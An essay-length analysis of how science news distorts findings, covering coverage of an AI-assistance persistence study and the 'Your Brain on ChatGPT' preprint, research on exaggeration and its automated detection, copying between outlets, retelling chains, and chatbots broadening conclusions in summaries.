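| Cramer | "impaired brain performance" | The brain | The whole second experiment, except for one figure |
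| Science and Technology Daily | Weaker ability to focus and persist (in translation) | Concentration | The unclear skipping result and the flat payment |
| Live Science | "erode your motivation" | A general loss of motivation, in the headline | From the headline, that the tasks were similar and the help had just ended |

Fast Company took its effect sizes from the flawed first experiment. Cramer reported that the AI group's solve rate was "approximately 20% lower" and that they abandoned problems "twice as often". In that experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 57%, about 22% lower than the other group's 73%, and its skip rate was 20%, nearly twice the other group's 11%. In the second experiment, the solve rate was only about 8% lower, and the skip rate was about 1.4 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Cramer went straight from the first experiment to the one on reading,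 without telling readers that the larger and better second experiment had found smaller effects. But the article's figure that 61% of participants asked for direct answers comes from the second experiment.

The "20%" is also a relative difference, which sounds larger than the gap of 16 percentage points. The more serious change is in the headline. The researchers recorded answers and skipped problems, which can indicate something about performance on fractions, but "brain performance" suggests that they found something physical or general. Cramer did usefully report that people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group and that AI gave no advantage in the first part of the reading experiment. Carnegie Mellon University, which helped produce the research and where the study's first author, Grace Liu, is a doctoral student, reprinted the article on its website with the headline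 unchanged.

Engadget's errors are easier to trace because some are so specific. Its writer reported that the AI group lost access halfway through the exam, but they lost it after 12 of 15 problems. The writer also attributed findings about dependence and burnout to the researchers, who measured neither. The article describes the study as following people who use AI for work such as writing, coding and brainstorming. Those examples come from the researchers' description of what chatbots can help with. The participants worked on fractions and read short texts.

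Engadget quoted Liu and colleagues' paper as saying that "sustained AI use erodes the motivation and persistence that drive long-term learning", and added that these effects accumulate. It left out the "if" that precedes those words in the paper. Liu and colleagues were describing what would happen if long-term use had the effect they fear, which their experiments could not test, but Engadget's readers would take it as a finding. The article did mention that the work had not yet been peer reviewed and that people who asked for hints had less trouble.

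Other sites then passed on Engadget's version. NoypiGeeks, a technology site, repeated the "halfway" error and the joke that the paper's title tells you everything you need to know. A summary by speckx, *Study Finds AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, presented dependence and burnout as the researchers' findings. Someone working from the paper would be unlikely to make these mistakes. Hoodline's *ten minutes with ai and students tap out study warns* (2026) introduced a different error by calling the participants students. The researchers had recruited adults of all kinds through Prolific.

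China's Science and Technology Daily reported that the second experiment had gone exactly the same way as the first, and that the former AI users either answered wrongly or gave up, while people who had not used AI persisted and did better. In fact, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems. The article opens with co-author Brian Christian at the University of California, Berkeley, and came out five days after Berkeley's press release, so the release was probably one of its sources.

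The Decoder reported the details best. Its headline is strong, but "as an answer machine" at least narrows the claim to one way of using AI. The article explains the flaw in the first experiment, reports that the difference in skipping in the second was not statistically significant, and mentions that participants were not penalised for wrong answers. Its claim of the "first large-scale causal evidence" goes too far, because Liu and colleagues cite earlier randomised trials, including one in which high school students did worse without help after practising maths with GPT-4. Still, a reader who read past the headline could have formed a fair view of the study. The Live Science article also opened with a more careful claim than its headline, about people who rely on AI for simple problems and then attempt "similar tasks" without it.

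By October the headlines had moved from problem-solving to persistence, motivation and concentration. These make a more worrying story than mistakes with fractions, but persistence was the weaker of the study's two main results, and the researchers had not measured concentration.

### Who wrote "10 minutes"?

The ten-minute figure came from the researchers. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes. In an October version of the abstract, they wrote that effects emerge "after only brief interactions with AI (∼10 minutes)", and in the introduction they referred to a "10–15 minute session". Outlets could repeat the figure without exaggerating the paper, although it describes how long people used AI, not how long the effect lasted.

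On 9 October 2026, Berkeley issued a press release with the headline "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The journalist Elise Cutts (2026) reports in her newsletter article *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* that the release also called the work a "landmark study", and that the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised it on the social network Bluesky two days later. He compared the experiment to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and then taking the shovels away partway through. People who lost their shovels might well dig less, but nobody would conclude that shovels damage the ability to dig.

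Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, replied that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" by suggesting that ten minutes of AI will erode thinking. He said the authors had never advocated such language, and he did not think they were to blame for "weird writeups" they didn't endorse. Bergstrom disagreed "vehemently". He argued that a newspaper may not let scientists check a story but a university press office does, so it is "ABSOLUTELY the author's fault" if a release misrepresents the work. Cutts agreed with him on that point because she regards university press releases as advertisements over which scientists have considerable control.

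The two men may have been arguing about different things. Dubey wrote about "the press", which could mean news outlets, while Bergstrom meant a university press office. It also matters which author had the chance to object. Berkeley's press office would more naturally have sent a draft to Christian, the co-author with a Berkeley affiliation, than to Dubey, who works at the University of California, Los Angeles. When a paper has five authors at several institutions, some of them may never see a particular release.

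Dubey's complaint about the language is harder to accept, because much of that language is in the paper. Liu and colleagues write that "AI assistance erodes precisely these capacities", meaning the ability to regulate effort and persist. They refer to "measurable erosion" after brief exposure in their conclusion, and say their work fills a gap in research on how AI "erodes cognitive processes". A press officer could build most of Berkeley's headline from these phrases and the ten minutes in the abstract. Sumner and colleagues judged press releases on health research by comparing them with the papers, and by that standard the headline would hardly count as an exaggeration.

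Reporters could find support in the paper for either a cautious or a sweeping headline. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues urge caution about treating the results as broad evidence that AI lowers persistence and ability "for all tasks". But after the reading experiment, they describe reduced persistence as "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving".

Some of the researchers went further when they spoke to journalists. Dubey told the news site Futurism, in a comment quoted by Engadget, that rapid deployment of AI in education could produce a "generation of learners" who will not know what they are capable of. According to Science and Technology Daily, Christian extended the concern from primary school classrooms to the world's leading experts. These are legitimate worries, but three sets of short online exercises cannot show that they are coming true. Reporters who write about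 a threat to human thinking may be following what the scientists told them.

The paper's wording became somewhat milder over time. Liu and colleagues posted the preprint in April 2026, and Engadget quoted from it that AI assistance "comes at a heavy cognitive cost". In the October text, the same passage reads "it can come at a cognitive cost", but the spring coverage had already used the stronger wording. By October the study had gone through peer review for the Conference on Language Modeling, where the team presented it that month. An appendix on the excluded participants still contains the words "To address your concern", apparently left over from a reply to a reviewer. None of this establishes why the team softened the sentence.

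The stronger version also stayed on Liu and colleagues' project page, which summarises the study for a wider audience, including the phrases "heavy cognitive cost" and "just ∼10 minutes". For the second experiment, the page reports the significant difference in solved problems but omits the unclear difference in skipping, although it reports skipping for the other two. It then lists as a key finding that people were "significantly more likely to give up". A journalist who relied on this page could not have known that the second experiment, the largest of the three, did not clearly support that claim, but The Decoder's writer evidently read the paper.

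### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

Cramer's article linked the fractions study to earlier research connecting AI use with "cognitive decline", and cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study as an example. That study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is a preprint that Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab posted on 10 June 2025. Its title echoes an American anti-drugs advertisement, "This is your brain on drugs".

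Kosmyna's team did measure brain activity. They recruited 60 students from universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes to write each short essay, according to *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), a Nature news report reprinted in Scientific American. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third had no online help. The analysis covered 54 people, 18 in each group, who each wrote three essays. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and those who had written without help switched conditions.

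The students wore caps with electrodes that recorded tiny changes in voltage, a method called electroencephalography, or EEG. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes were statistically related, which is different from physical connections between nerve cells. The group without online help had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, and the ChatGPT group had the least. ChatGPT users were also worse at quoting from essays they had just written, which is not very surprising if a chatbot wrote much of the text.

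Less connectivity doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking. Kosmyna told the Nature reporter that greater connectivity can be a sign of deeper engagement, but also that someone is thinking inefficiently or is overwhelmed. She laughed off the idea that the study had found stupidity or a "brain on vacation", and said a short study of a few dozen people could not show the effects of habitual AI use.

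The preprint mainly warns of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up when people let AI do their thinking. The evidence that this harm lasts comes from the fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help. Their connectivity increased, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the beginning. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, noted in the same report that only 18 people took part in this session and that they were writing on topics they had already covered. People who switched to ChatGPT also showed more connectivity, though one might expect less if the chatbot simply made the brain less active.

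In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to be 95% sure of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict target, but the study's 54 participants fall far short of it. The study's researchers ran as many as 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and the critics could not tell how these had been selected or whether the results had been properly corrected for the number of tests. The preprint also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

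Their most useful point for a journalist is that a "significant connection" in the study meant a link between two electrodes that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections therefore had fewer links that were significantly stronger than the other group's. The count doesn't measure how strong its connections were overall, so it doesn't show "weaker brain activity". In the beta frequency range, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the people who wrote unaided.

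The behavioural results don't fit the simple claim that outside help causes cognitive debt either. Stanković and colleagues note that Google users, who also had help, were not detectably worse at quoting their essays than people who had no help.

The coverage quickly dropped these details. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes how it spiraled into headlines about ChatGPT "making you dumber", and Ness Labs' *Is ChatGPT really rotting our brains?* mentions others asking whether it may rot your brain. "Dumber" turns a difference between groups during a writing task into a lasting loss of intelligence, which the team had not tested. "Rot" suggests physical decay. An EEG recording of someone writing a short essay could not show either.

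Kosmyna and her co-author Eugene Hauptmann responded with a page of questions and answers. By 21 June, eleven days after the preprint appeared, the programmer Simon Willison had quoted the page on his blog and remarked on the "low quality coverage" the paper had attracted. In the version Willison (2025) copied, Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask people, and journalists in particular, not to use "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". A longer version, *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), adds "passivity" and "trimming", and a second list that includes "brain scans", "brain damage", "impact negatively" and "terrifying findings". They also complained that many people and media outlets had used chatbots to summarise the paper, which "adds to the noise".

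Most of these requests are reasonable. Most readers don't picture an EEG recording when they hear "brain scan", and the study found no damage. But asking journalists to avoid "harm" and "impact negatively" is awkward when the preprint's own title includes "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt", which implies something bad. According to Stanković and colleagues, the researchers also concluded that prolonged use may impair cognitive engagement and learning, which a reporter could hardly explain without suggesting a negative effect. The researchers had not written "brain rot", but their title and its debt metaphor made it easy to write a story about lasting decline.

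The stronger version kept spreading despite the questions and answers. Almost a year later, Cramer cited the study as an example of research on "cognitive decline" and wrote that people who used language models had underperformed across a "four-month experiment". The sessions were spread over four months, but each person spent a total of about an hour on the three main essays. Researchers also leave out details when they summarize the study. *PAUSE* (2026), a September paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, gives the sample of 54 and correctly calls the work a preprint, but it reports "lingering effects" without mentioning that only 18 people took part in the session behind that claim.

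## Which changes of wording alter a finding, and can they be measured?

Press officers and reporters have to reword findings because few readers could follow the originals. Most of this rewording is harmless, but eight kinds of change can leave readers with a different finding. The table gives a made-up example of each.

| Change | Before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation becomes cause | Coffee drinkers had less heart disease | Coffee protects the heart | Counted, mostly in health research |
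| A sample becomes everyone | Students at one university slept badly | Young people sleep badly | Counted |
| A past result becomes a present-tense law | Statins reduced heart attacks in this trial | Statins reduce heart attacks | Counted within papers |
| Certainty rises | The drug may slow memory loss | The drug slows memory loss | Counted |
| A caveat disappears | Scores fell, but the effect may not last | Scores fell | Counted, mostly in health research |
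| A test result becomes an ability | The program passed a medical exam | The program can practise medicine | Cases only |
| A model becomes the thing | The drug cleared plaques in mice | The drug clears Alzheimer's plaques | Counted for animals, cases only for computer models |
| A tool becomes an agent | Researchers found a drug using AI | AI discovers a drug | Counted as a style, not finding by finding |

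The change of wording that matters most in AI news happens when a test score is reported as a general ability. The wider claim may be true, but the test score alone doesn't establish it. Nobody seems to have counted how often this change occurs.

One headline can change a finding in several ways. Berkeley's press release on the fractions study turned skipped problems into "your ability to persist at hard things". This wording replaces behavior on a test with a general ability, the study's sample with every reader, and a past result with a general claim in the present tense.

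### What the counts show

Many findings become too broad before a press officer sees them. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, examined 533 articles in four leading medical journals. In 280 of them (52.5%), at least one conclusion or recommendation was not limited to the country or region where researchers recruited the participants. Only about a tenth of those articles gave any reason to think the result would apply elsewhere. Broad claims of all kinds appeared in 84% of the articles in the Lancet but 19% of those in JAMA (the Journal of the American Medical Association), which tells authors in its guidelines to limit conclusions to the population they sampled.

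The 52.5% is not an error rate, because a single generalization anywhere in an article was enough for it to count, and a generalization can be true. For example, a vaccine that works in one country will usually work in another.

Of the same articles, 46% used generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate findings in different wordings. Past-tense versions seemed about a third of a point less widely applicable than generics on a five-point scale, and very slightly more credible. Hedged versions, with "might" or "the study suggests", seemed a little less credible. The past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied by half a point more than it lowered laypeople's.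 A scientist may therefore think that "reduced" clearly limits a result to one trial, when many readers take less notice of the tense.

Headlines about Alzheimer's research often omit that a study used mice. *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* (Triunfol and Gouveia, 2021) examines 1,535 headlines about studies that used mice, 69.5% of which did not mention mice or animals. When the paper's title mentioned mice, 46% of the headlines did too, compared with 10% when the title left them out. Triunfol and Gouveia conclude that news writers tend to follow the scientists in whether they mention mice.

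Much of that gap arose because the study counted listings on the website Alzforum, which use papers' original titles, as news headlines. Once the researchers removed headlines copied word for word, the figures were 20% and 14%, a much smaller gap but still unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the copies also raised the share of headlines that left out the mice, to 83% (910 of the remaining 1,095).

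The wording of AI research can make a correlation sound like a cause. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, a common method is to train a small program to read a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the property is decodable. Researchers often write that the model "encodes" the property, which can also suggest that the model's answers depend on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that 53.5% of 185 claims in such papers were worded in a way that allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. It attributes this to loose terminology and does not conclude that the results are unreliable.

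*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures how far writers treat a tool as a person. The method hides the tool's name in each sentence and uses a language model to estimate which words belong in the gap. The score rises as "he" or "she" becomes more probable relative to "it". A sentence about a system that was "able to defeat human players" scores high, while one about developers using a system scores low. The average score was higher in 13,719 news headlines with their opening lines than in the abstracts of computer science and statistics papers, including the papers that the news stories cited.

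Headline writers like short, active verbs whatever the subject, so comparing averages for two styles of writing can't show which headlines changed a claim. A change that researchers can count also doesn't necessarily change readers' views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 815 people in which human-like descriptions made little or no difference to their immediate views of AI.

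### Grading the strength of a claim

Coding each paper and its coverage takes people hours, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Wright and Augenstein's *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) does this for causal claims, using a simpler version of the seven-point scale the Cardiff team had applied by hand.

| Level | Kind of claim | Typical wording | Example |
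|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "not related to" | One player's gesture was not related to the other's |
| 1 | Correlation | "associated with", "predictor of" | One player's gesture was associated with the other's |
| 2 | Possible cause | "may", "might" | Seeing a gesture may make a player copy it |
| 3 | Cause | "increases", "leads to" | Seeing a gesture makes a player copy it |

The method compares the sentence that states the main conclusion in the paper's abstract with the matching sentence in the press release. Each sentence gets a level. The release exaggerates the conclusion if its level is higher than the abstract's and downplays it if its level is lower. If the levels are equal, the pair counts as the same.

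*Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021) gives a real example of exaggeration from a study of the game rock paper scissors. According to the abstract, a rock or scissors from the player who could not see "was predictive of an imitative response" from the player who could. "Predictive" signals a correlation, so the sentence is at level 1. In the press release, players "subconsciously copy each other's hand shapes, significantly increasing the chance" of a draw. "Increasing" is a causal word, which puts the release at level 3, two levels above the abstract.

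The result is easy to reproduce but crude. The abstract describes imitation in one direction, by the player who could see, whereas in the release the players copy each other. The scale doesn't measure that change. Its score for the causal wording may also be too harsh, because a player who can't see can't copy the other, so the set-up already rules out one rival explanation for the match.

Wright and Augenstein kept 663 of the 823 pairs that the Cardiff team had coded, dropping those for which they couldn't find the right abstract. The press release exaggerated in 144 pairs (22%), matched the abstract in 406 (61%) and downplayed the claim in 113 (17%). Downplaying was nearly as common as exaggeration, although it gets far less attention.

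They then tested whether a small language model could make the same classifications after training on very few examples. The model is given the scientists' claim and the reporters' claim, then fills a gap in a sentence describing the reporters' claims. Favouring words such as "mistaken" or "false" counts towards exaggeration, while "preliminary" counts towards downplaying. In a second version, the model fills a gap about the strength of each claim separately, and the program compares the two grades.

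The usual score for such tasks, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives each possible verdict equal weight. A program that answered "same" every time would be right for 61% of the pairs but score about 25. The model scored 47 when it judged the pairs directly. When it graded the sentences separately, it scored 57 after training on 200 graded sentences and 100 pairs, and 61 after training on 4,500 graded sentences and the same pairs. On average, when the best version gave a verdict, it was correct about 60% of the time. That might be enough to help a person decide which releases to check first, but it is too unreliable to justify accusing a particular press officer of exaggerating.

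The model did best on correlations. It did worst when one sentence contained a definite causal claim and the other a tentative one. This weakness matters because dropping a "may" is an easy way to exaggerate a finding.

Grading a single sentence can be much easier. The program in *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) scored 89 on sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts. It found causal claims in 31% of 81,132 such conclusions, even though observational studies often can't establish a cause. But these sentences come from a clearly labelled part of the abstract, and the program has to get only one right at a time. Wright and Augenstein's best program scored about 64 on sentences from press releases. The 2025 program also treats "can increase" as a full causal claim, whereas the original Cardiff scale put it one step below "increases".

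### Four labels for each finding

Wührl and colleagues, whose figures for computer science appear above, wanted to measure more than cause and correlation. Their raters judged 515 pairs of findings from news stories and 322 from Twitter in four ways. They identified the kind of relationship in each finding, rated its certainty on a four-point scale and chose the more general finding in each pair. For sensationalism, they saw four findings at a time and picked the most and the least sensational.

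| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets | Agreement between raters | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker claim becomes causal | 14.2% | 12.4% | 0.21 | 57 |
| Certainty rises | 33.0% | 32.9% | 0.20 | 59 |
| Finding becomes more general | 42.5% | 67.4% | 0.20 | 47 |
| Finding becomes less general | 28.5% | 16.5% | 0.20 | 47 |
| Finding becomes more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% | 0.45 (correlation) | 0.61 (correlation) |

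In the first four rows, agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and the program's score is macro-F1. Sensationalism is a continuous score, so the last two columns of its row give correlations.

Tweets generalized findings much more often than news stories did, perhaps because a tweet has no room to describe the sample. Tweets were no more likely than news stories to turn a weaker claim into a causal one.

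Wührl and colleagues also report that the stated causal relationship changed in 54% of the findings and the level of certainty in 60%. Only about a quarter of the causal changes turned a correlation, or a denial of any relationship, into a causal claim. Some of the others weakened the claim.

Some of the measured changes may not be real, because the raters judged causality and certainty one sentence at a time and often disagreed about the same sentence. If one group rates a paper's sentence "somewhat certain" and another rates an equivalent news sentence "certain", the figures show a rise in certainty even though the meaning hasn't changed. Wührl's team combined several ratings of each sentence, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

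The team then ran its programs on 35,150 matched findings from papers and news stories. This time the great majority of news findings kept the causal relationship from the paper. The results probably differ in part because the hand-rated sample left out pairs that were almost identical.

The best programs in the table were small models trained for each task. Wührl and colleagues also gave three chat models from 2023 the same instructions as the human raters. None scored above 30 on certainty, which is about what guessing would achieve.

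### How well do current models do?

Newer models are much better at judging certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini decide which of two versions of a finding sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. The model judged every pair twice, in opposite orders. If it chose a different version each time, the pair counted as a tie.

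To check the method, 129 people rated pairs from a set of 240. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with other people's. The correlation for Wührl's program was 0.16 lower than GPT-5.4-mini's. A small current model is therefore a better guide to how certain a sentence sounds than one person picked at random, but a correlation of 0.47 is still modest, and the test covered only certainty.

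Belem's team also applied the method to 397 findings and the sentences that journalists had written about them. Certainty changed in 23.9% of the pairs, and more often when chatbots did the rewriting. Wührl's 60% came from the same collection of findings, but both the sample and the method were different. Wührl's sample included tweets and left out the easiest pairs. Belem's model compared the two sentences side by side and could report no clear difference, whereas Wührl's raters had to place each sentence on a scale by itself. A figure for how often the news distorts certainty therefore means little unless readers know how it was measured.

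*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures overstatement inside AI papers, which a comparison of paper and press release misses. It uses 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two leading AI conferences. For each claim, a program finds the relevant evidence in the rest of the paper, including tables and figures, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

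In one demonstration, the team reworded a claim about how an AI model's internal representations of sentences move during training but kept the evidence the same. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof, while a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

A smaller model that James and colleagues trained for the task reached 0.58 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5-mini without special training. The target scores came from eight other language models, which judged each claim first from the paper alone and then again with its peer reviews. Two people with relevant expertise checked only 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62. The 0.58 is therefore mostly evidence that one model can learn to judge as a panel of other models does.

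Both GPT models in these tests are small versions, and stronger ones are now available. Nobody seems to have tested the strongest models on a full set of paired papers and press releases that covers cause, certainty, scope and missing caveats.

### What a comparison of sentences misses

Better models won't settle what the right answer is. The people in Belem's study agreed with one another only weakly (0.25, where 1 is perfect), and a program that matches their average can predict how a sentence sounds to most readers, but not whether the evidence justifies it. If a careful author writes that a treatment "was associated with" recovery in a randomised trial, and the press officer writes that it "helped patients recover", the claim-strength scale records an exaggeration. But the press officer may be right, because a good trial can establish a cause.

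Most of the labelled data is about health. Wührl's collection includes some computer science, and the claims in James's collection are all about AI but aren't paired with press releases. None of these collections was built from company announcements, where the original evidence may be a video or a table of test scores.

Comparing matched sentences also misses anything the writer left out. A program would have flagged little in Cramer's figures for the fractions study, because the problem was the experiment the article skipped. Similarly, a program that matched the careful opening of Live Science's story with the abstract would rate the report as faithful, but anyone scrolling past the link would have read only the headline about eroded motivation.

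## What do aggregators, social media and chatbots add?

An outlet that copies a story word for word brings it more readers but no new errors. Most of the distortion comes from rewriting, because each writer can misunderstand the previous one or drop something important. In one experiment, people who summarised each other's summaries of medical studies lost the main conclusion more often than people who worked from the original studies. Chatbots also rewrite, and in a 2025 study most of the ten AI models tested described findings more broadly than the scientists had.

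### Copying between outlets

The best-known count of copying, *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008), compared each item in two weeks of British domestic news from 2006 with agency copy, press releases and other outlets' stories. The sample included 2,207 items from the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from television and radio.

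| Where the story wholly or mainly came from | Newspapers | Television and radio |
|---|---|---|
| News agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Public relations material | 19% | 17% |
| Any of these | 60% | 34% |

The first two rows add up to more than the third because press releases often reach newsrooms through an agency. Of the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from public relations material, 47% closely matched an agency's version. Readers could rarely tell, since only 1% of the newspaper stories credited an agency and 72% carried a journalist's name.

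Health stories depended most on public relations, with 37% coming wholly or mainly from it. The Daily Mail, for example, reproduced a drug company's release about a hay fever vaccine without adding anything. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues connect this dependence with workload. The number of journalists on national newspapers had stayed fairly steady for two decades, but they were producing three times as much copy.

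These figures measure how much outlets depend on press releases, not how much distortion results, because a copy of an accurate release is also accurate. But an outlet that only copies a release misses a chance to catch its mistakes. In 2006 an online finance company publicised research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient. Newspapers repeated the release fairly uncritically, while BBC radio's Today programme invited a psychologist, who criticised the research on air.

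The 2006 percentages are a poor guide to the present. *Copy, paste, and publish*, a review of 46 papers from 1999 to 2024, found mixed results and differing definitions of copying.

A shared mistake can show who copied whom, as the "halfway" error did with NoypiGeeks and Engadget. A reader of both articles might think the second confirmed the first.

When an editor corrects a story, versions on other sites stay as they were unless someone updates them, and an aggregator with no reporters has little reason to do that. By the time the Sun and the Mail dealt with their riot stories, versions had appeared in three other countries. New research can also contradict a finding after the story is published. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (Patro, Baruah and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 conclusion by Dumas-Mallet and colleagues that journalists prefer to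 cover initial findings and rarely tell the public when later work disconfirms them.

### Passing a message down a line

Psychologists study retelling with an experiment that resembles the party game "telephone". Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and then talked about it with the second person, who talked about it with the third, and so on.

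In one chain presented as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second passed on 13 of them. Only three reached the end of the chain, all distorted. People in the chain also added seven new claims, two of which reached the end.

Losses were heaviest in the first two links. After that, each piece of information, whatever its kind, had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each link. But statements in favour of triclosan disappeared faster than statements against it, so the messages became shorter and more negative.

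People tended to pass on the side they agreed with, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.25). In the team's computer simulations, messages drifted towards the group's initial beliefs, so a group that started out thinking triclosan harmless might have made the messages more positive. The study therefore doesn't show that bad news always spreads better than good news.

The people in those chains were talking from memory, whereas a blogger or reporter usually works from a text. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) came closer to that situation in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* by giving paid online workers 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker shortened an abstract to about 1,000 characters, the next cut that summary to 500, and three more cut it to 250, 125 and then 64, roughly the length of a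 headline. Each abstract went through eight such chains. Other workers shortened the original abstract directly to each of the five lengths. Because the chain summaries and the direct ones had the same length limits, differences between them should come from the retelling.

The chains damaged the conclusion most. They were less likely than the direct summaries to state it fully, by more than 15 percentage points according to the paper's results section and about 25 according to its introduction. Less important details were preserved better. Of the facts still intact at 64 characters, 29% in the chains were about the participants and 4% were conclusions, compared with 14% and 13% in the direct summaries.

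One of the abstracts reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but that they were less likely to die once the researchers had accounted for smoking and other differences. This is hard to fit into a few words, and by the fifth link of one chain, the summary contradicted the study.

When workers retold the best summary from the previous stage, most kinds of fact survived about as well as when someone worked from the abstract, or better, though the exceptions included the conclusion. Summaries that kept more of the abstract's key terms also tended to lose less meaning in later retellings. A clear, accurate press release may therefore give reporters a better starting point than a difficult paper, as long as they check the conclusion against the paper.

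Correcting a story from its original source helps with the facts, but may not make the story much less alarming. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains of eight people who passed on written messages, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. They split each chain at the sixth position, where one person received only the previous message and another also received the balanced articles that the first person in the chain had read. People who saw the articles distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% for those who did not. In the nuclear chains, however, their messages were still more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than the messages of people who hadn't seen the articles. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

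### Exaggerated health news on Twitter

Patro's team tested whether exaggerated stories spread further on social media, using 14,686 tweets that linked to news stories the Cardiff researchers had already coded. Tweets that shared exaggerated stories got an average of 0.21 retweets, compared with 0.17 for the others, and 0.06 likes, compared with 0.05.

That is a small advantage, and exaggeration may not be the cause. Stories about lifestyle and childhood were among the most exaggerated, and people may like sharing those topics anyway. Some news outlets also exaggerated far more than others, so the retweets could reflect who their readers were. Patro and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for topic or outlet.

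A larger share of the tweets about exaggerated stories appeared more than a year after publication. These late tweets contained more words expressing opinions or realisation, which the researchers interpret as the "wisdom of the crowd" beginning to recognise exaggeration. Their examples don't support this very well. One late tweet began "did you know?" and linked to a story claiming that violent homes have the "same effect on brains of children as combat does on soldiers", which sounds more like passing on the claim than doubting it. The study does show that people can keep sharing a story long after it is published.

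### Chatbots that broaden the findings

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in *Royal Society Open Science*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries written by ten AI models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

Two people read every text and coded its conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

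- It used a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action, for example that doctors should offer a treatment.

A third person, who didn't know which texts came from an AI, coded 100 of them independently and mostly agreed. The researchers then compared how often the originals and the summaries had broad conclusions. They judged only whether the AI had added a broad conclusion, not whether the conclusion was justified.

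Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the AI summaries had one, both when the researchers only asked for a summary and when they also told the AI not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
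| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's highest figure, 73%, comes from the last row, where 93 summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the original abstracts. Only the other 80 abstracts could be broadened in this way, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of them.

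Peters and Chin-Yee single out Anthropic's Claude models as faithful because the models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed only two. A model with no leaning either way should do each about equally often.

The percentages count these changes equally, but some matter much more than others. One paper reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and a chatbot switched to the present tense, writing that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would notice, since tense had only a modest effect in Peters's later experiment. LLaMA 3.3's summary of a diabetes drug trial was worse. The abstract stated that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in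 young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which leaves out the 26 weeks and adds a claim about safety.

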